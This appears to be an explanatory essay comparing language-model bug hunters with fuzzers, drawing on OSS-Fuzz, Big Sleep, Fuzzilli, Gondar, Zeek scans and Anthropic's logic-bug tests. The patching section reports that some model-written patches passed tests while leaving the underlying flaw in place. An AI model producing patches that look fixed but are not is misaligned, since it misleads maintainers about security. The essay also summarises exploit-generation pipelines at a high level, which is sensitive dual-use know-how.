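In November 2024 Google reported that fuzzers had found 26 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, using harnesses that language models had written or improved. The model drafts a harness from the function's source and the code that calls it, fixes any compilation errors, and runs the harness briefly to catch mistakes in it. After a longer run, the model sorts the crashes into real bugs and harness faults. In one of Google's examples, which involves SQLite, a harness tried to open data in a table that didn't exist, and the model corrected it by creating the table first.

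These harnesses reached more than 370,000 lines of code that OSS-Fuzz had not covered, across 272 projects. The affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Google believes that the bug in OpenSSL had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. The gap in SQLite's fuzzing was of the same kind, but much more recent.

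Another of the 26 was in cJSON, a library for reading JSON, a common data format. A human-written harness already tested the function that contained the bug but had missed it, and a new harness for the same function found it. Google explained that running a line of code doesn't test it under every setting and in every state, which is also why coverage doesn't reveal the generate_series bug. Still, 26 is small beside the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then.

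*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes a more automated system called fuzzlab. Fuzzlab first ranks a project's functions by how likely they are to contain bugs, using signals such as risky memory operations and recent changes. A language model then writes harnesses for the highest-ranked functions and rewrites any that fail to compile, crash immediately or stop discovering new paths too early.

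Over three weeks in April and May 2026, fuzzlab tested 50 open-source projects and recorded more than 100,000 crashes. Removing duplicates left 696, of which fuzzlab classed 550 as real and 141 as false positives. The language model decides which crashes are real, so not all 550 are confirmed bugs, let alone vulnerabilities. Two of the system's finds are public and have official vulnerability numbers.

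One is in Oracle's VirtualBox, which runs a simulated computer inside a real one. The program checked that a value was between 0 and 2 and logged a warning if it was not, but then carried on. An attacker inside the simulated computer might have used this to break out. SQLite had the same permitted range, and its check also failed to stop the program from using a bad value. The other find was in ModSecurity, a filter that protects web servers, where one request with an empty parameter could halt the server process. The same mistake appeared in three files, probably through copying, so a search for variants of one might have found the other two.

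A system like fuzzlab could well have closed the harness gap in SQLite, since a function that developers had just rewritten would have scored higher on recent changes. But a harness that reaches seriesBestIndex would only recreate the conditions of the team's AFL run. For inputs with a strict format, fuzzlab also uses the language model to generate valid values meant to steer the program down chosen paths. That would solve the problem of queries that the parser rejects, but fuzzlab might still miss this bug because the query that triggers it follows a path that harmless queries have already taken.

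## What language models and fuzzers each find

The Big Sleep team made modest claims about how its agent compared with fuzzers. In the Google Project Zero post, the team suggested that language models might uncover "a distinct set of vulnerabilities" and hoped that the models' explanations of crashes would greatly reduce the work of sorting and fixing bugs. But it had only one find as evidence, called its results experimental, and expected a target-specific fuzzer to be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities.

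Glazunov and Brand had already been cautious because they thought solving Naptime's benchmark problems was closer to running a targeted fuzzer during a manual review than to independent research. They pointed out that a researcher working on a real program also has to choose where to look and work out how much of the program's state an attacker can control.

### Big Sleep and Fuzzilli on V8

The closest test of these claims is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares Big Sleep with the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs to expose faults in such engines, so it is the kind of target-specific fuzzer the team had expected to match its agent.

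Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added V8 code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many instances, the first of which usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new commits and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both report through ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files them in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports filed from April 2026, when Big Sleep's automatic runs on V8 began, to the end of September.

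| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Labelled vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep has the higher total, but it includes many configuration and integration faults, especially from its early runs. In one case, V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly. These were legitimate bugs but had little effect on security, and Fuzzilli is well ahead when they are excluded.

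Fuzzilli's 178 reports, however, include many that developers never acted on. Groß describes one that ClusterFuzz filed on 11 May and closed the same day because the test case had stopped crashing V8. It was most likely a duplicate of another report, which ClusterFuzz had failed to match because the two crashes looked slightly different. When developers fixed the bug in the other report, this crash stopped too. Groß therefore kept only vulnerabilities that had at least one fix referring to them and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour.

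About 47% of Big Sleep's labelled vulnerabilities passed this filter, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's. A fuzzer running on many machines can easily reach one bug by several routes, and each route may look like a new crash, so the lower figure doesn't mean that most of Fuzzilli's crashes were false alarms.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie, which seems right. If each of the 82 fixes had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 37 would occur more than 40% of the time. Also, when both tools reported the same bug, the filter seems to count it for only one of them, since developers would mark the other report as a duplicate.

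Even a tie is a large change from 2024. Fuzzilli is a mature tool built for this job, and Big Sleep matched it within six months of regular use. Some of Big Sleep's success may be a newcomer's advantage, if reviewing new commits also led the agent to older bugs nearby that Fuzzilli had missed for years. The agent had similarly strayed from its seed commit in the SQLite run. Results from another six months would show whether Big Sleep keeps finding bugs at this rate.

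The comparison covers one program, and Google owns both the program and the tools. Groß was also first author of *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the fuzzer. If his authorship biased the comparison, it presumably favoured the fuzzer, but Google has an obvious interest in Big Sleep looking good. Groß gives the exact bug-tracker searches behind the raw counts, which makes the counts easier to check.

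Groß did not compare costs. Google had put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but had not done the same for Big Sleep, and had not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding what to run, because the significance of 45 fixes depends on how much each system cost to run.

### How much the finds overlap

Tools that find the same number of bugs could be finding the same bugs or completely different ones. Groß estimated the overlap in two ways and got 25% and roughly 60%.

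The 25% comes from the bug tracker and covers bugs that both tools reported. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that if Fuzzilli finds a bug within hours and developers fix it promptly, Big Sleep may never analyze the faulty code. Reports of the same bug can also be hard to match, as the case from 11 May shows.

For the higher figure, Groß ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both approaches could find in principle. A bug can therefore count as shared even if one tool never had the chance to report it. This figure could instead be too high, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of some of the older bugs.

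By either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, and Groß recommends using both. The team's guess about a distinct set of vulnerabilities therefore holds up fairly well for V8.

But low overlap between what language models and fuzzers find is weaker evidence of a real difference between the methods than it looks, because language models also often find different bugs from each other. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that a company called Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects with the same framework. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one appeared in the results of all three models, 20 in those of two models, and 100 in those of only one.

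If the findings of three language models overlap that little, those of Big Sleep and Fuzzilli might overlap by only 25% even if both tools were good at finding the same kinds of bug, because each search finds only a fraction of the bugs in the code. The comparison lacks a control, which would compare separate runs of the same tool. Two six-month runs of Big Sleep on the same code might not find many of the same bugs either.

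A difference in the kinds of bug found would settle the matter, but the evidence for one is patchier. In a 2023 conference talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith said that concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, remain hard to find by fuzzing. However, the research organisation Epoch AI notes that Mozilla rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. So models may find many bugs that fuzzers miss without finding any that would surprise an expert.

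### Joining agents to a Java fuzzer

Team Atlanta, which found the earlier SQLite bug, explains more clearly why a fuzzer misses certain bugs. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes tests of Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, and of Gondar, a system that combines Jazzer with language-model agents.

The team assembled 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source Java projects. Of these, 19 were publicly catalogued, 20 came from the AI Cyber Challenge, and the team planted the other 15, following real patterns. It ran the fuzzer Jazzer on each target with 3 cores for 12 hours, then with 50 cores for 24 hours. Jazzer triggered eight vulnerabilities each time.

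In the larger run, Jazzer never reached the vulnerable code in 25 of the 54 cases. In another 21, it reached the code but did not trigger the fault. Half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. The missing inputs needed a particular structure and meaning, such as a valid archive containing a malicious file path, and random changes rarely produce such inputs.

This lends some support to the Big Sleep team's reading of its 150 CPU-hour AFL run, since it shows that a fuzzer can be stuck in a way that more computing time doesn't fix. But it can't show that AFL was stuck on the SQLite bug, which a short and quite ordinary query could trigger.

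Gondar first lists "sinks", the places where a program does something dangerous with data, such as running a system command. Conventional analysis finds thousands of candidates, and a set of filters, including an agent that reads the code, cuts them to a few hundred. A second agent writes inputs meant to reach each sink, and a third tries to turn the inputs that succeed into working exploits. Jazzer runs alongside and mutates all the inputs the agents produce, including those that failed, while the agents pick up any Jazzer input that reaches a sink.

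Gondar's best configuration exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities, and Team Atlanta reports that Gondar exploited 35 of the 46 that Jazzer had missed. Seven vulnerabilities were exploited only when the agent and Jazzer were combined. For one of these, in Apache ZooKeeper, the agent built an archive that was almost right, and Jazzer's mutations made the last change.

These results are impressive, but the design favours Gondar. Team Atlanta built both the system and the benchmark, and more than a third of the benchmark comes from the competition that Gondar was built to enter. Gondar also looks specifically for dangerous calls, which is where these vulnerabilities are. Jazzer is a general-purpose fuzzer, and a fuzzer that could build archives or XML documents for each target would have been a stronger baseline. The study therefore doesn't test the Big Sleep team's view that a target-specific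 fuzzer would do as well.

Team Atlanta compares the $3,264 it spent on the large Jazzer run with $392 for Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model, which exploited 35 vulnerabilities. This comparison overstates the cost of fuzzing for the bugs it could find, because the small Jazzer run found the same eight vulnerabilities as the large one with about 3% of the computing time. At the same price per core-hour, the small run would have cost roughly $98, or $12 per vulnerability, close to the $11 per vulnerability for Gondar with GLM-5.

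### Scans of code that was already fuzzed

Benchmarks contain known bugs. Scans of Zeek, an open-source program that monitors networks for attacks, are one example of what language models find in working code. Zeek's developers were already using OSS-Fuzz, memory checkers and compulsory code review when they began scanning it with OpenAI's models in April 2026.

*90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that the first scripted scan produced 146 findings, 68 of them rated high. Many were doubtful because they were in rarely used functions or in components that are off by default, because the model had not verified them, or because it had misapplied Zeek's security rules. Still, a good share were real. Outside organisations then ran their own scans, and at one point Zeek had 105 open security issues after the developers removed duplicates. None of the findings in the developers' own scans was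 critical, the level Zeek reserves for problems such as an attacker running code. Most of the early findings were ways to exhaust a computer's resources, and some were crashes.

The scans' results differed, much as in Echo's test. The security firm Trail of Bits sent 37 reports in its first batch, and the developers already knew of 12. They knew of 27 of the 42 from Canada's signals intelligence agency, but only six of the 39 in Trail of Bits' second batch. The known share ranged from 15% to 64% even though every scanner was a language model. That range is wider than the gap between Groß's two estimates, one for a model and one for a fuzzer. At least four scans independently found the same bug, but only one found a use-after-free, a serious memory error in which a program uses memory it has already released.

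Typanski points out that OSS-Fuzz caused a similar flood when Zeek first adopted it, with 24 bugs in the first round and 19 later, and that it still finds bugs. Any comparison of these numbers depends on which tool ran first. OSS-Fuzz had already found the bugs that were easy for a fuzzer before any model scanned the code, so the models could find only what fuzzing had left. Some of those bugs may have been in code that no harness reached, as in SQLite. If the models had scanned the code first, fuzzing might have seemed to be the better way to find bugs that other tools miss.

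### How well models explain what they find

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking compiled programs apart, had a similar experience in October 2026 with 372 reports from an Anthropic scanner. The reports were on code that years of fuzzing and static analysis had already covered, and each came with a test case, a crash log and an explanation. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), describes trying them all and spotting no false positives. Trail of Bits' reports to Zeek also came with scripts to reproduce the bugs and real verification, and Typanski thought them far better than Zeek's own early results. In 2024 the Big Sleep team had noticed that its agent explained the bug much better once SQLite had crashed. These reports suggest that language models are generally good at explaining a bug once they have a crash to work from.

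Judging a bug's severity is harder. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, 14 of which had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. Severity depends on how people deploy a program and what an attacker must already control, which often isn't clear from the source code. Glazunov and Brand had identified attacker control as a difficulty in 2024.

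Models are weaker still at repairing bugs. Zeek's developers accepted only about half of the patches that models proposed, and almost always changed them first, often because a patch was too narrow or too restrictive. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex vulnerabilities to fix. The models seldom closed every route to exploitation without changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample is small and was chosen to be difficult, but the failures resemble those in Zeek. The Big Sleep team hoped for savings on both diagnosing and fixing bugs, and the savings on diagnosis have arrived sooner.

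### Bugs that cause no crash

Like ordinary fuzzing, Big Sleep's run on SQLite counted only crashes as finds. If the query had returned the wrong rows without crashing, the agent would have had nothing to report. This limit mattered in practice because, according to the agent's output, the seed commit might have fixed bugs of this kind.

Such faults are called logic bugs, in which the program breaks one of its own rules, or invariants, without doing anything a memory checker would detect. Fuzzers can find them if someone supplies a suitable oracle. Manuel Rigger did this for wrong answers in SQLite, and *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents oracles for flaws in the barrier browsers put between websites. But a person has to devise each oracle, and it fits only one kind of rule.

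Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests whether language models can work out the rules for themselves. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers collected 21 logic bugs disclosed since 2016, nine in SQLite and the rest in image and compression libraries. They gave the model the unpatched code and let it submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug for each method. A bug counted as found if an input made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently.

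The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests for suspected bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show that the program is correct and looks for a step that fails. The other two methods used the model to assist a fuzzer and to drive symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values lead down each path through the program. The researchers gave the model only the code in one set of trials, and in the other they also gave it the rule the program was supposed to obey.

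| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by the model | 0 | 13 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The difference between the columns suggests that the hard part is working out what the program should do. Given the rule as a hint, the model could nearly always find the violation. The difference also makes heavy memorisation unlikely, even though the bugs were public, because a model that had memorised them shouldn't have needed the hint. Newer models did better without the hint. Code review from source alone found one bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 with Claude Mythos 5.2.

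Fuzzing scored strikingly low, even with the rule supplied. The trial may have put fuzzers at a disadvantage, because a fuzzer tries enormous numbers of inputs and needs a precise check to pick out the few worth submitting. The researchers also tested fuzzing assisted by a general-purpose model, so the result is weak evidence about specialised tools like Rigger's. Testing those tools on the nine SQLite bugs would be fairer, and closer to the contest the Big Sleep team expected a fuzzer to win.

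The model worked without an oracle, but the researchers still needed one to mark its answers. They used the patched version, which doesn't exist for a bug that nobody has found yet. For new bugs, someone or something else has to confirm that the model is right about the rule. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes such a check on a new bug in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Claude produced a five-line program that the compiler should have rejected. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who knew the language to check it before he filed a report. Further candidates were still waiting for the same check, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

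A proof that a computer can check can also replace the crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A checked proof removes doubt about whether the model's reasoning holds, but it covers only the properties that someone has written down. For SQLite's planner, someone would have to state exactly which rows every query should return.
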